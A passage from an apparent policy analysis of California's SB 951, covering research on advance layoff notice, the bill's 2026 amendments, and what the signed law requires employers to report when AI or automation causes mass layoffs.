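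To separate the effect of notice from that of severance, the economists used a second comparison. Workers under 55 received larger severance payments when more of the colleagues laid off with them were over 55. In this analysis, an extra month of notice reduced time without work by 0.6 months over two years and raised pay in the next job by 1.7%. Severance worth about a month's pay did not raise later wages and lengthened the time without work by 1.5 months.

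When companies in California pay workers instead of giving them notice, the workers receive the same money but lose the chance to look for a job while they still have one. In Sweden, the same amount of searching was 12% to 28% more likely to lead to a job when the person was still employed. But only about 30% of workers looked for jobs after being notified, up from about 10% before, and people with longer notice searched less during the first six months.

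The costs were substantial too. The economists compared revenue per worker at firms with similar-sized layoffs but different notice requirements, and estimated that a worker's output falls by about a third after notification. They also found that employers met the longer requirement mostly by keeping workers on longer rather than warning them earlier. The table shows their estimates per worker eligible for longer notice.

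| Effect of the longer notice rule | Months of pay |
|---|---|
| Less time without work and higher pay afterwards | +1.16 |
| Lower output while on notice | −0.49 |
| Output lost because workers moved to other jobs later | −0.38 |
| Net effect | +0.29 |

The net gain has a standard error of 0.35, so the data are compatible with no gain or a small loss. The calculation also leaves out any effect on hiring. The study provides much stronger evidence that the workers themselves were better off.

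### American studies of displaced workers

American researchers have mostly relied on the Displaced Worker Supplement, a government survey that asks people every two years about jobs they have recently lost. But employers often choose whom to warn. If they give more notice to long-serving staff, or to people they expect to struggle, simply comparing workers by how much notice they received mixes the effect of notice with the effect of those differences between workers.

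*A Word of WARN-ing* (Malik and Rabier, 2025) summarizes the early research. Christopher Ruhm found in 1992 that written notice modestly reduced joblessness, with the benefits concentrated among women, nonwhite workers and heads of household in areas of high unemployment. John Addison and Pedro Portugal found in the same year that written notice mainly helped white-collar workers. Most studies found no effect on later earnings. Much of this research covered notice that employers gave voluntarily, so it is weak evidence about what a legal requirement would do.

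The federal WARN Act took effect in 1989. Addison and McKinley Blackburn reported in 1994 that the share of displaced workers with at least 30 days' written notice had not risen in the law's first three years. If the law did not lead to more notice, it could hardly have helped workers, and comparing workers before and after it would not show whether notice helps.

Earlier research used survey data that ended too early to show the later increase in notice. The Cleveland Fed's *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act* (2024) extended the same survey to 2022, with about 45,000 displaced workers. The share with at least 30 days' written notice rose from about 9% in 1990–1991 to about 20% in 1992–1993, with increases in every region, and stayed near that level. The delay may have occurred because employers didn't know about the law or doubted that anyone would enforce it; workers filed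 few lawsuits until 1991.

Malik and Rabier then tested whether notice required by law improved workers' prospects. They studied 17,086 displaced workers between 1993 and 2019, using the layoff notice laws that seven states, including California, adopted from 2003 onward. These laws raised the chance of getting at least 30 days' notice by about four percentage points. Their preferred estimate is that notice reduced the chance of a jobless spell by 5.3 percentage points for workers who got it because of these laws. That is a modest improvement, since almost 90% of people without such notice had a jobless spell. The effects on later employment and pay were uncertain.

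The result is fragile because the laws changed so few people's notice. The standard method divides the change in joblessness by the change in notice, which was only 0.04, so it multiplies the change in joblessness by 25. A three-point difference between states, which could easily have another cause, becomes an effect of 75 points. The standard method produced estimates of 72 to 79 points, which Malik and Rabier rejected as implausible. They instead used a technique that gives more weight to workers whose notice probably depended on the law. Its estimate is close to the 4.8 points in their simple comparison of people with and without notice, so it is hard to tell how much of the bias in that comparison it removed.

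Bhagia (2023), in *Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity*, considered state laws unusable for this purpose because California and New York introduced theirs after recessions, when workers' prospects were changing anyway. Malik and Rabier found no sign that notice was already rising in states before they adopted laws, but they acknowledge that such tests can miss real differences. Stable notice rates also would not rule out differences in the job market.

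### Employers that give late notice or none

A longer notice period does not help workers whose employers ignore it. *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003), a Government Accountability Office report, estimated that the federal act applied to 24% of the 8,350 large layoffs and plant closures in 2001. Employers gave notice in 36% of the covered cases, and about 68% of those notices were on time. Multiplying these shares suggests that workers got the full notice required by federal law in only about 6% of all large layoffs and closures. Some employers also gave notice when the act did not require it.

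Coverage should be better in California because Cal-WARN lacks the federal percentage test, which alone excluded about 415,000 workers in 2001. But employers often don't comply, giving notice of 46% of covered closures and only 26% of covered layoffs. A company that automates a department usually stays open, so AI job cuts probably count as layoffs, for which employers comply less often.

Some notices were missing because of payments or waivers, and others because of confusion about the law. Employers also worried that staff would leave early or sabotage the business. Of 23 employers that had given notice and spoke to GAO, 17 said some workers had resigned early, but only two called this a hardship. Two of the 23 had experienced sabotage.

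An earlier survey had similar results. Morra (1993), in *Dislocated Workers*, told a Senate subcommittee that 29% of responding employers had seen productivity fall after giving notice, while 61% had spent less than $500 on the notices. About 47% thought their workers had found jobs sooner. All of these employers had chosen to comply, and only 251 of the 397 surveyed replied, so the survey largely misses the companies that most feared giving notice. State agencies fared worse than workers in getting timely notice. Of the notices sampled, 54% reached the agencies less than 60 days ahead, and 20 arrived after the layoff or closure.

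The effect on hiring is harder to observe, because nobody can survey the people a company would have hired under a different law. In an abstract in the American Economic Association's conference program *The Effects of Advance Layoff Notice* (2024), the economist Tomer Ifergane reports that termination notice discourages companies from creating jobs. He used a model fitted to Israel's economy, where notice applies to individual dismissals as well as mass layoffs. Despite the effect on job creation, he concludes that Israel uses notice too little.

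The extra 30 days of notice in SB 951 would have delayed the savings from automating a job by up to a month, a small cost compared with the years of wages the company could expect to save. The delay might have mattered to a company short of cash, but it would rarely have decided whether a company automated a job or hired someone.

### Layoff notices as an early signal

Reyes also wanted SB 951 to provide the state with data, and research on existing notices is encouraging. In *Advance layoff notices and aggregate job loss*, Krolikowski and Lunsford (2024) totaled the workers affected by notices they collected from state agencies. Changes in the total came before changes in new unemployment claims, the unemployment rate and private employment. An earlier version, *Advance Layoff Notices and Labor Market Forecasting* (Krolikowski and Lunsford, 2020), found the strongest signal one and two months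 ahead, as one would expect from a 60-day notice rule.

Fallick, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Layoff Notices and Worker Outcomes*, estimate that notices cover about 1.5% of private-sector layoffs and discharges. Notices can still predict the rest if large and small layoffs tend to rise and fall together. But a count of workers replaced by AI that relies on these notices will be far too low because it omits most layoffs. If large companies automate sooner than small ones, it will also misrepresent which jobs are disappearing.

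Fallick and colleagues matched layoff notices from five states with payroll records to see how far employment fell at each workplace in the six months after the notice. They found, in preliminary results, that many of the announced cuts did not happen. This lends some support to the California Chamber of Commerce's argument against AB 1356, that employers who must decide early will warn too many people. It is also a reason for EDD to check AI notices against later payroll records before counting the jobs as lost.

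On the state's side, the cut from 90 days' notice to 60 mattered mainly to the local staff who have to arrange help for workers before they leave their jobs, because those staff would have had up to 30 days less warning.

### Ninety days or sixty

A 90-day law can get workers longer notice. The Cleveland Fed found that after New York raised its requirement from 60 days to 90 in February 2009, the median notice there rose from close to 60 days to close to 90. There was no such rise in Illinois, which kept its 60-day requirement. The Cleveland Fed did not study what happened to the workers afterwards, so its findings don't show whether the extra 30 days helped them. That effect would also be harder to measure because New York's law took effect during a severe recession.

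Bhagia's study comes closest to the comparison senators needed. She used survey data from 1996 to 2020 on people who had lost full-time jobs with health insurance. She compared those who had more than two months' notice with those who had one to two months, weighting the groups to match in age, education, industry, pay and other characteristics. In the first 12 weeks, the share leaving unemployment was seven percentage points higher among those with longer notice, mostly because more of them went directly to another job.

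Among people still unemployed after 12 weeks, those with longer notice found work more slowly than those with shorter notice. Bhagia attributes this to the most employable people having already left the longer-notice group, not to harm from the notice. Her categories are also broader than the choice in SB 951. "More than two months" could mean 65 days or a year, and "one to two months" includes people with only 31 days. Weighting cannot remove differences that the survey did not record, such as how well a worker got on with the manager who decided when to tell them.

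The Swedish estimate implies that an extra month of notice would shorten a worker's time without a job by about 18 days. The effect in California could be larger, because a third month of notice may be more useful than an eighth, or smaller, because the Swedish workers were older, had long service and might have had unusual difficulty finding work. A reasonable guess is that the extra 30 days would have helped a minority of workers noticeably and given most of the others another month's pay.

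Giving notice to people who would otherwise get none may do more good than lengthening it for people already entitled to 60 days. Malik and Rabier found the largest increase in notice, 6.8 points, in states whose laws covered firms with fewer than 75 employees, versus 3.4 points elsewhere. But the Cleveland Fed found no discernible effect when states broadened their coverage, though its samples for individual states were small. If Malik and Rabier are right, workers may have lost more in May 2026 from the narrower trigger and causation standard than from the shorter notice period.

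### Workers whose occupation is shrinking

None of these studies can show how notice affects workers when AI is replacing their occupation. The Swedish study covers layoffs through 2016, Malik and Rabier's covers layoffs through 2019, and Bhagia's uses survey data through 2020. The American survey records whether a workplace closed, a position was abolished or there was too little work, but not whether software took over the job.

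Earlier notice may help less when AI causes the layoffs. Searching while still employed helps only if suitable jobs exist, and a customer service agent replaced by a chatbot may find that other call centers are also replacing agents with chatbots. In Sweden, workers given longer notice appeared less likely to change occupation or industry, although the estimate was imprecise. Part of their gain may therefore have come from finding similar work, which becomes scarce when an occupation shrinks.

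The studies could also overstate the benefit to workers as a group. If 500 people are competing for 100 remaining jobs, someone with an extra month to apply may get one at the expense of someone else. A comparison of individuals would count this as a benefit of notice, even though no more people would be working. Retraining avoids that problem, but while 90 days is enough for a short course, most people would need longer to qualify for a different profession.

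Malik and Rabier found the largest benefit among workers with no education beyond high school, whose chance of being out of work for more than a week fell by 9.2 percentage points. They urge caution about the figure, which rests on a few states. But it fits the idea that notice most helps people who would not otherwise have expected the layoff.

Under SB 951, notices would also have told workers that AI was the reason for the layoff, which ordinary notices omit. A call center agent who learns that software has taken over the work has a reason to look for a different kind of job from the start, instead of spending the first two months applying to other call centers. Nobody has tested whether workers use the information this way, but if they do, the benefit depends much more on whether the notice gives the reason than on whether it arrives 60 or 90 days ahead.

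## The Assembly folds the bill into existing law, June to August 2026

The Assembly passed SB 951 on August 31, 2026, by 56 votes to 15, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the same day. Four rewrites in two months had replaced Reyes's separate act with, mainly, a set of questions about AI that employers would answer in notices they already owed under Cal-WARN. Most of the changes narrowed the bill, but a new causation standard extended it to far more layoffs.

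### A trigger of 50 workers

The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment approved the Senate's version 5 to 0 on June 10. In the committee's analysis, available through CalMatters, the coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill's trigger of 25 workers in 30 days was far lower than Cal-WARN's trigger of 50.

Reyes raised the trigger to 50 on June 22. She also limited the rules for private employers to those with a covered establishment, which must have 75 or more people. The firm of 400 that replaced 30 people in accounts would no longer have owed notice under either law.

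The amendment also settled a conflict in the May text, which counted job losses over 12 months in one place and over 30 days in another. Reyes chose 30 days, so a company could have replaced 49 people every month, or 588 a year, without giving notice.

Reyes removed several other provisions the coalition had complained about at the same time. Employers would no longer have to justify using an AI tool, and EDD would publish summaries instead of a database of individual notices. Reyes also replaced the bill's own rules on back pay, lawsuits and complaints with Cal-WARN's existing enforcement rules, which eliminated the provision for complaints by "third or uninterested parties".

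The bill still covered some layoffs that Cal-WARN did not. If a bank had used the same software to eliminate 10 jobs at each of six California offices in one month, Cal-WARN would not have required notice, because it applies to each establishment separately. The June text did not limit the count to one site, so all 60 job losses would apparently have counted. The bill also still covered long-serving contractors and public employees.

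The coalition thanked Reyes for the amendments but kept opposing the bill. It argued that the Legislature should wait for the review of Cal-WARN that Newsom had ordered in May.

### Public employers' objections

Counties, cities, special districts and the University of California took an "oppose unless amended" position, meaning they would drop their opposition if the author made certain changes. Rural County Representatives of California led a coalition of local governments that asked for a complete exemption.

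Its best argument was that the right of first bid could conflict with civil service rules. Public agencies fill most jobs through civil service systems, which are supposed to reward merit. These systems have detailed rules on competitive examinations, minimum qualifications, seniority and reemployment lists of people who lost their jobs in earlier cuts. Suppose a county replaced 50 records clerks with software and then had an opening for a benefits caseworker. The county's rules might favor the person with the best examination score, or someone on the reemployment list, but SB 951 would have given the displaced clerks the first bid.

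The May amendments were meant to resolve such conflicts by letting union contracts override the right. But civil service rules are often in statutes, city charters and local ordinances, which the exception did not mention. The local governments said that even where there was a contract, employers, unions and eventually courts would have to decide whether it conflicted with the bill.

The local governments also argued that they already had to notify unions when a technology would significantly harm their members. The Meyers-Milias-Brown Act, California's law on labor relations in local government, requires agencies to "meet and confer" with unions about changes to pay, hours and working conditions. The argument is reasonable as far as protecting unionized workers is concerned, since they might get more from bargaining than from a notice. However, it does not address the bill's other aim of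 collecting data, because an agency that negotiates with a union does not have to send any to EDD.

The Education Code already sets a calendar for school district layoffs. Districts generally have to warn permanent staff by March 15 if they plan to lay them off at the end of the school year. That is more than three months' notice, so a 60-day rule would have added little for those workers.

For school districts that followed this calendar, the May text had replaced the layoff notice with an annual report to EDD. The June text extended this arrangement to community colleges, but the drafting was careless. It exempted community college districts that already gave these notices, then listed community college districts again as employers without any exception.

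The labor federation did not directly answer the public employers in the letters the Assembly committees quoted. It defended the right of first bid as a way to soften AI's effect on existing staff, and Gonzalez had already said the state needed data on public jobs as well as private ones. Several large public-sector unions also supported the bill, including SEIU California, the California Teachers Association and the California School Employees Association. Unions like these negotiate the contracts that local governments said the bill would disrupt, so their support suggests they considered the risk acceptable.

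### One layoff under two laws

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had a broader concern about running SB 951 alongside Cal-WARN. The two laws would have covered different employers, counted different people and required notices to different officials. An employer might have been subject to either law or both.

The committee's July analysis gives the example of a community college district that replaces both employees and independent contractors with AI. The district would send the contractors a notice under SB 951 and the full-time employees a notice that satisfied both laws. It would have to notify city council members and county supervisors about the contractors, and also the chief elected official of each city and county about the employees.

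The example is flawed because Cal-WARN does not cover community college districts, which the same analysis lists among the employers that SB 951 would add. But private companies did face the problem. If a software firm had replaced 55 employees and 15 long-serving contractors at one office, Cal-WARN would have covered the 55 employees, and SB 951 would have covered all 70 people. The June text would have let the firm combine the two notices, but the firm would still have had to work out what each person and official was entitled to receive.

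Reyes agreed to move the layoff rules into Cal-WARN. The committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2 on July 1, and the new text appeared the next day. The bill no longer created a separate California Worker Technological Displacement Act. Instead, an employer that owed a Cal-WARN notice would have to add certain details if AI or other automation had caused the layoffs.

The right of first bid and the 60-day limit on discharge were also removed. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group had complained that the bill gave employers duties they did not have in "economically driven layoffs of the same size". The committee likewise noted that people replaced by AI would have rights that other laid-off workers lacked. This objection has some merit, since a clerk who loses a job because sales have fallen needs a new one just as much. The best argument for treating the two groups differently is that someone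 whose occupation is shrinking could especially benefit from a chance at another kind of job in the same company.

The February version of the bill would have extended notice to many workers who were not already entitled to it. After the move, from July, the bill extended notice to nobody new and only added more information about the reasons for job losses to notices that workers were already due. The layoff rules no longer applied to contractors, public employees, or the bank that spread 60 job losses over six offices.

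No other active bill would have covered public employees. Assembly Bill 2530, by Assemblymember Jessica Caloza, would have added public agencies to Cal-WARN for layoffs of every kind, but the Assembly Appropriations Committee had already held it, which usually ends a bill's chances for the year.

The July rewrite also removed contract workers and the grouping of locations from SB 951's layoff rules. These were the two features Newsom had objected to when he vetoed AB 1356. The committee said the change was meant to avoid confusion and did not mention the veto, but the new text gave Newsom much less reason to reject the bill.

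### From "in whole" to "in substantial part"

The June text still applied only to layoffs "caused in whole" by AI or other automation. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group told the privacy committee that such a cause was "nearly impossible to establish". It argued that companies cut jobs for several reasons at once, including economic conditions, tight budgets, reorganizations and changes in demand, and that these reasons interact with the adoption of new technology. It cited New York, where it said no employer had attributed layoffs solely to AI.

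The committee's staff agreed with the group that no layoff was ever likely to be due solely to AI. The group wanted the bill to fail, but the committee used its argument to strengthen the bill. Reyes accepted an amendment that changed the standard to "in whole or in substantial part".

Suppose a company lays off 60 support workers because a chatbot now answers many of the questions and because it has lost a large customer. The result under each standard depends on how much the chatbot contributed to the decision:

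- Under "in whole", the AI rules do not apply even if the chatbot accounts for 90% of the decision.
- Under "in whole or primarily", the March standard, they apply if the chatbot accounts for more than half.
- Under "in whole or in substantial part", they probably apply at 40% and probably do not at 5%.

The new standard is easier to meet because nobody has to rule out every other cause, but it only partly answers the group's objection. A lower required share does not help a company that cannot tell how much of a layoff is due to AI. The bill also did not define "substantial", so a company that put the chatbot's contribution at 15% would have had to guess whether that was enough.

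California courts use a similar phrase in negligence cases. Judges tell jurors that a "substantial factor" must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause of the harm. If a court read SB 951 the same way, 15% might well be enough. But a court could require more, because layoffs differ from accidents.

The July wording only partly restored the February wording, because it kept the March requirement that the technology be "replacing or automating" positions. A company that laid people off to pay for data centers, as Oracle did, would still have had a good argument that the rules did not apply.

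Moving the rules into Cal-WARN made a looser causation standard more reasonable. In the June text, whether an employer owed any notice under SB 951, and so whether it might owe back pay, depended on causation. In the July text, the employer owed a Cal-WARN notice whatever the cause, and causation affected only what the notice had to contain. An honest employer that was unsure of the cause could include the extra details with little downside.

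The change also resolved the contradiction in the May and June texts between the "in whole" trigger and the instruction to list layoffs "substantially" due to AI, because both parts of the rule now used roughly the same test. It also made clearer that the trigger applied to the layoff as a group. If a company cut 60 jobs, 30 because of software and 30 because a contract had ended, AI would be a substantial cause of the layoff, and the notice would list the 30 jobs lost to software.

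This could leave EDD unaware that software had replaced some workers. A company that replaced 30 people with software and laid off nobody else would report nothing, because 30 is below Cal-WARN's threshold. A company that cut 500 jobs, 30 of them because of software, might also report nothing about the software, because 6% of a layoff is arguably not a substantial part.

### The end of the hiring disruption notice

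The July rewrite simplified the layoff rules but extended the hiring disruption notice, which remained separate, to more employers. The June text required the notice from private employers only if they had a covered establishment. The July text required it from any employer with an "establishment", whatever its size, and from every kind of public employer, including the school districts that previously had their own arrangement.

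The causation standard for the notice also became "in whole or in substantial part". At the privacy committee's suggestion, Reyes made clear that an employer could have to give notice even while it still employed people in the job. For example, a hospital that kept its current medical transcriptionists but permanently stopped hiring new ones because of speech recognition software would have had to notify EDD.

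For the first time, employers also faced a fine of up to $500 a day for failing to send this notice, and the July text set no limit on the number of days. The 12-person accounting firm that replaced its retiring bookkeeper with software could have owed $182,500 if it overlooked the notice for a year. The text waived the fine for employers that paid their laid-off workers what they owed them within three weeks. The firm had not laid anyone off, so it was unclear whether the waiver would apply automatically or not at all.

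In June, the Assembly labor committee's staff had advised Reyes to set a minimum number of positions for the hiring notice. The Assembly Appropriations Committee placed the bill on its suspense file on August 5 and passed it with amendments, by 10 votes to 3, on August 13. The amendments limited the notice to larger employers, rather than setting a minimum number of positions, and changed how it applied to contractors, according to the one-line summary in the committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026). The accounting firm would presumably have been exempt, but a large company could still have owed a notice over a single position.

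Eight days later, on August 21, the Assembly suspended one of its procedural rules by 55 votes to 17 and amended the bill on the floor to remove the hiring notice. The new text instead required EDD to submit one report to the Legislature, by January 1, 2028, on how AI was affecting hiring.

Cost was probably one reason for this decision, since the Labor Commissioner's office had expected investigations of hiring freezes to be expensive. Employers had also objected to the notice from the start, and a study fit better with the review Newsom had already ordered.

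The study avoids some of the notice's problems, because EDD can look for falling demand across an occupation without asking each employer to explain its layoffs. But a single report will describe hiring at one point in time, while the notices would have produced quarterly figures. If AI keeps changing as quickly as it did in 2026, parts of the report could be out of date within a year of publication.

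The Assembly Appropriations Committee had already blocked Assembly Bill 1898, by Assemblymember Nick Schultz, which was another possible source of data. The bill would have required employers to give workers a yearly list of the AI tools used at their workplace and their effects on jobs.

The August 21 amendments also dropped the requirement that employers name the company that developed, sold or leased the technology. Employers would report only its category or type. This resolved most of the coalition's remaining objection about trade secrets and supplier relationships. It made little difference to laid-off workers, who gain more from knowing that a chatbot has taken over their work than from knowing who made it. Researchers lost more, because they would be unable to use the notices to compare the effects of different companies' products.

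In a smaller correction, the August text added "or other automated technology" to the questions about AI so that employers using conventional machinery, such as a warehouse with ordinary robots, would know how to answer.

### The final votes

Assemblymember Isaac Bryan presented the bill on the Assembly floor on August 31, the last scheduled day of the session. Eight members did not vote. The bill then returned to the Senate, which had to agree to the Assembly's amendments before the bill could go to the governor.

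LegiScan lists that last vote as 30–10 in its roll calls but 29–10 in its history of the bill. The California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2026) also records 29–10. Either count was enough to pass the bill, since a bill like this needs only 21 votes in the 40-member Senate. Senators also gave final approval that day to SB 947, McNerney's bill on automated firing and discipline, by 28 votes to 10.

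### The nine versions

The table shows SB 951 from its introduction to the text Newsom signed, based on the bill versions and committee analyses on CalMatters. The causation standard shown is the one for layoffs.

| Version | Notice period | Trigger | Causation standard | Hiring notice | Worker rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2 | 90 days | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever is less | "In whole or in substantial part" | For any reduction in hiring, or end to it, due to AI or automation; to EDD and local bodies | Right of first bid and 90-day ban on discharge, at employers with more than 100 workers |
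| March 26 | 90 days | Same | "In whole or primarily" | Only for a permanent end to hiring for an occupation or position, "directly and primarily" due to AI or automation | Same |
| April 9 | 90 days | Same | "In whole or primarily" | Same | First bid as before; discharge allowed for cause, with the ban extended to employers of every size |
| April 22 | 90 days | Same | "In whole or primarily" | To EDD and the local workforce board only | Same |
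| May 14 | 60 days | 25 workers in 30 days | "In whole" | To EDD only; AI or automation must be the whole cause | First bid unless it conflicts with a union contract; limit on discharge cut to 60 days |
| June 22 | 60 days | 50 workers in 30 days | "In whole" | Same | Same |
| July 2 | 60 days, under Cal-WARN | Cal-WARN's own: mass layoff of 50 or more employees, relocation or termination at a covered establishment | "In whole or in substantial part" | Employers of any size; AI or automation must be at least a substantial cause; fine of up to $500 a day | No first bid or limit on discharge |
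| August 13 | Same | Same | "In whole or in substantial part" | Larger employers only; new rules on contractors | None added to Cal-WARN |
| August 21 (signed September 30) | Same | Same | "In whole or in substantial part" | None; one EDD report by January 1, 2028 | None added to Cal-WARN |

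## What the law signed on September 30, 2026 requires

Newsom signed SB 951 on the last day he could sign or veto the year's bills. Employers that owe a Cal-WARN notice must now add four items to it if AI or other automation is a substantial cause of the job losses. The law does not define "substantial". An employer that leaves the items out may not have to pay anything.

### The signing and the reactions

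Newsom signed three other laws on AI at work the same day. SB 947 covers automated firing and discipline, AB 1883 restricts surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects brain data, and AB 1331 bans surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms.

Governor Newsom's published comments were about the whole package. "AI should expand opportunity — not come at the expense of workers and families," he said in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). He told reporters that the state had to do much more because the federal government wasn't leading, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The governor's office called the new worker protections "first-in-the-nation". That overstates how new SB 951 is, because New York had been asking employers about automation on its layoff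 notice form since 2025.

Employers already had to send workers written notices of mass layoffs, whatever the reason. ABC News made the law sound broader than it is by reporting that employers would have to send such notices if AI was responsible, and Giella described it in much the same way. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) was more accurate, reporting that employers must add information about AI to these notices.

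Reyes wrote on Facebook that workers "deserve to know" when AI could affect their jobs, and called the law an "important first step". The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) declared victory for the whole package but described SB 951 modestly, as giving workers "additional information on layoffs caused by AI". Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, said there was clearly still work to do.

Unions and reporters talked more about other laws than about SB 951. Labor leaders had pressed Newsom to sign nine AI bills and said his decision would affect their support if he ran for president, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026). The article's list of the day's new labor laws did not include SB 951.

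The technology writer Brian Merchant welcomed the package in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026), but acknowledged that some bills were narrow and that legislators had scaled others down. He quoted Samantha Gordon of the advocacy group TechEquity, who said the bills ensured that workers couldn't be "replaced without a safety net". SB 951 does not provide that safety net, since it gives replaced workers no extra pay, retraining or time. Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affected their members. That bill might have partly made up for the removal of public employees from SB 951 in July.

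The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed both SB 951 and SB 947, citing compliance costs and potential penalties, Xinhua reported. These objections are weak against the final version of SB 951. The law creates no penalty of its own, and the main burden on an employer is determining whether AI was a substantial cause of the layoffs and adding a few lines to a letter.

### What goes in the notice

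The enacted text, which CalMatters reproduces, adds the new duty to section 1401 of the Labor Code as subdivision (d). The duty applies when AI or "other automated technology" causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination "in whole or in substantial part" by "replacing or automating employment positions".

Suppose a company lays off 60 customer support agents in Sacramento. A chatbot has taken over the work of 25 of them, and the other 35 served a client that has left. The table shows what the company might add to its notice.

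| What the law requires | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| The number, occupation and work location of the layoffs "substantially due" to AI or automation | 25 customer support agents, Sacramento office |
| The job functions of those workers that the technology will take over | Resetting passwords and processing refunds |
| The "specific category or type" of system | Customer service chatbot |
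| A set statement at the top of the notice | "This notice is for a technology displacement" |

The statement would go at the top of the notice to all 60 agents, including the 35 who lost their jobs because a client left. The company doesn't have to tell any individual whether software has taken over their work. If all 60 have the same job title, an agent may not know whether to look for the same kind of job or a different one. A considerate employer could add a sentence to each letter saying whether software has taken over that agent's work.

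The law keeps the broad definition of AI from earlier versions of the bill. It also still covers "other automated technology" without defining it, so the difficult cases are likely to involve simpler technology. For example, an insurer might lay off 50 clerks because customers now enter their own details on a website. This case is arguable because the customers do much of the work, but the most natural reading is that the website is automated technology and the notice should mention it.

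The law requires employers to list the functions that the technology "will" automate, which suggests that an employer can't leave out the details just because it hasn't finished installing the software. The law is less clear about what an employer should do if it lays people off in the hope that AI will eventually do their work, but has no particular system in mind. Such an employer could not name a specific type of system, and might conclude that nothing is yet "replacing" the jobs.

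The word "specific" should rule out an answer such as "AI software", but the law doesn't list categories, so one employer might write "chatbot", another "large language model" and a third "workflow automation" for the same product. EDD could make answers more consistent by offering a standard form with examples.

It is less clear whether EDD can issue binding rules. The June version of the bill authorized EDD and the Labor Commissioner to adopt regulations, according to the digest on CalMatters, but the signed law does not. EDD can still publish guidance, but unless another law lets it make rules, an employer could dispute its definition of "substantial" and leave the question to a court.

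### What EDD must publish

EDD must publish a summary of the AI notices as part of its regular reporting on Cal-WARN, and a statewide summary every quarter. The law does not specify what either summary should contain, so EDD could list each employer with the jobs and systems involved, or publish little more than a total.

EDD also has to decide which layoffs to count. In the Sacramento example, the company laid off 60 people under a notice headed "technology displacement", but attributed only 25 of the layoffs to the chatbot. If EDD counted everyone covered by the notice, it would overstate the reported effect of AI by 35 jobs. Counting only the 25 would be closer to the wording of the law, which requires a summary of the "technology displacements" that employers report. EDD would be wise to publish both numbers to show how many of these layoffs had other causes.

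### Thirty support workers replaced

Suppose a company replaces 30 support agents in a 400-person office with a chatbot and lays off nobody else. It doesn't have to give notice of a 30-person layoff, so it doesn't have to disclose the role of AI, even though AI is the only cause. The agents may not learn about the layoff until their last day, and EDD may never learn about it.

If the company also lays off 20 people at that office within the same 30 days because sales have fallen, the total reaches 50, which makes it a mass layoff. All 50 workers are then entitled to 60 days' notice, and the company must include the AI details because software caused 30 of the job losses. Without the other 20 layoffs, the support agents would not be entitled to that notice.

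The result could also differ if the 30 agents were the last people at a call center the company was closing. Cal-WARN sets no minimum number of job losses for a termination, so the company would owe notice if the site had employed 75 or more people at any time in the past 12 months. If the chatbot was a substantial reason for the closure, the notice would have to include the AI details.

A covered establishment can also be "part" of a facility. A support department that had 80 people last winter and has 30 now might count as its own establishment, even within a much larger office. If the company then closed the department, the last 30 agents would have a reasonable argument that they were owed notice. Agents in a department that never had more than 30 people could not make this argument.

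### Sixty laid off, with AI as one of several causes

In the version above, the Sacramento company could easily divide the 60 job losses between the chatbot and the lost client, because different agents did different work. The chatbot accounts for 42% of the losses, which is probably a substantial part.

Most support departments aren't organized so neatly. Suppose instead that all 60 agents handled every kind of request, and that the company would have cut some jobs for either reason alone. Each agent's job then has the same two causes, and the company could reasonably give any of three answers:

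- It could report all 60, because the chatbot was a substantial cause of each job loss.
- It could estimate that the chatbot does the work of 25 people and report 25.
- It could decide that it would have kept everyone if the client had stayed, and report none.

The wording best supports the first answer, since the law requires the number of layoffs "substantially due" to the technology, and a layoff can be substantially due to two causes. But the second better shows how much work the software has taken over. The third is the weakest, at least if the chatbot allows the company to manage without the agents, though it is the easiest to defend in public because the client did leave.

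The numbers in EDD's summaries will therefore depend partly on how employers reason about causes. If half report as in the first answer and half as in the second, the total will measure neither the number of people affected nor the amount of work automated. A few sentences of guidance could fix this, even if nonbinding, since most employers that have already decided to disclose would presumably follow them.

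The employer initially decides whether AI was a substantial cause of the layoffs, and nobody has to approve that decision. It doesn't have to explain its reasoning or send EDD any evidence, and if it decides that AI was not a substantial cause, it doesn't have to report that either. EDD then can't tell from the notice whether the employer considered the question and answered no, never considered it, or has never used AI. New York's form includes the question, so every employer that files one at least sees it.

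### Hiring stops, but nobody is laid off

If a company installs a chatbot and therefore stops replacing support staff who leave, shrinking the department from 200 people to 140 in a year, it does not have to notify workers, EDD or local officials. This is true even if its managers openly attribute the reduction to the chatbot.

Such companies are relevant only to the study of hiring that EDD must send to the Legislature by January 1, 2028. The new section 1402.7 defines a technological cessation in hiring as a permanent end, caused "in whole or in part" by AI or other automation, to hiring or contracting for an occupation or position. The department above would fit the definition if the company never intended to hire support agents again, even though 140 agents still worked there and even if other departments were hiring.

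"In part" is a looser standard than "in substantial part", so software could be a fairly small reason for the decision and still count. This does little harm in a study, which imposes no obligations on employers. It would matter much more if legislators later copied the definition into a rule that employers had to follow.

The study must cover AI's effects on hiring practices, including its impact on industries and occupations across the state and in its regions. Beyond that, EDD has to include only "one or more" of four things:

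- recommendations for requiring employers to give public notice when AI leads them to stop hiring
- trends in hiring demand, according to how exposed each industry or occupation is to AI
- an account of how businesses use AI and how this affects their hiring
- a summary of existing research

EDD could therefore write a report with no recommendations, or one that relied heavily on other people's research. A general literature review would not be enough, because national studies are unlikely to show what is happening in Fresno, for example. The law does not require employers to answer EDD's questions, so the department will probably have to rely on job advertisements, payroll records and voluntary surveys. These can show that companies are hiring fewer bookkeepers, but they are much less reliable for showing why.

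The recommendations could be the most important part, because the study gives EDD a chance to work out when a notice like the dropped hiring disruption notice should be due, what it should contain and how to keep the information accurate. The section expires on January 1, 2029, a year after the report is due, and the law doesn't provide for a second report.

### If an employer leaves out the AI details

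As before, an employer that gives no notice can owe back pay and a civil penalty. The difficult case is an employer that sends its notice on time, complete except for the AI details. The table shows the relevant sections of the Labor Code.

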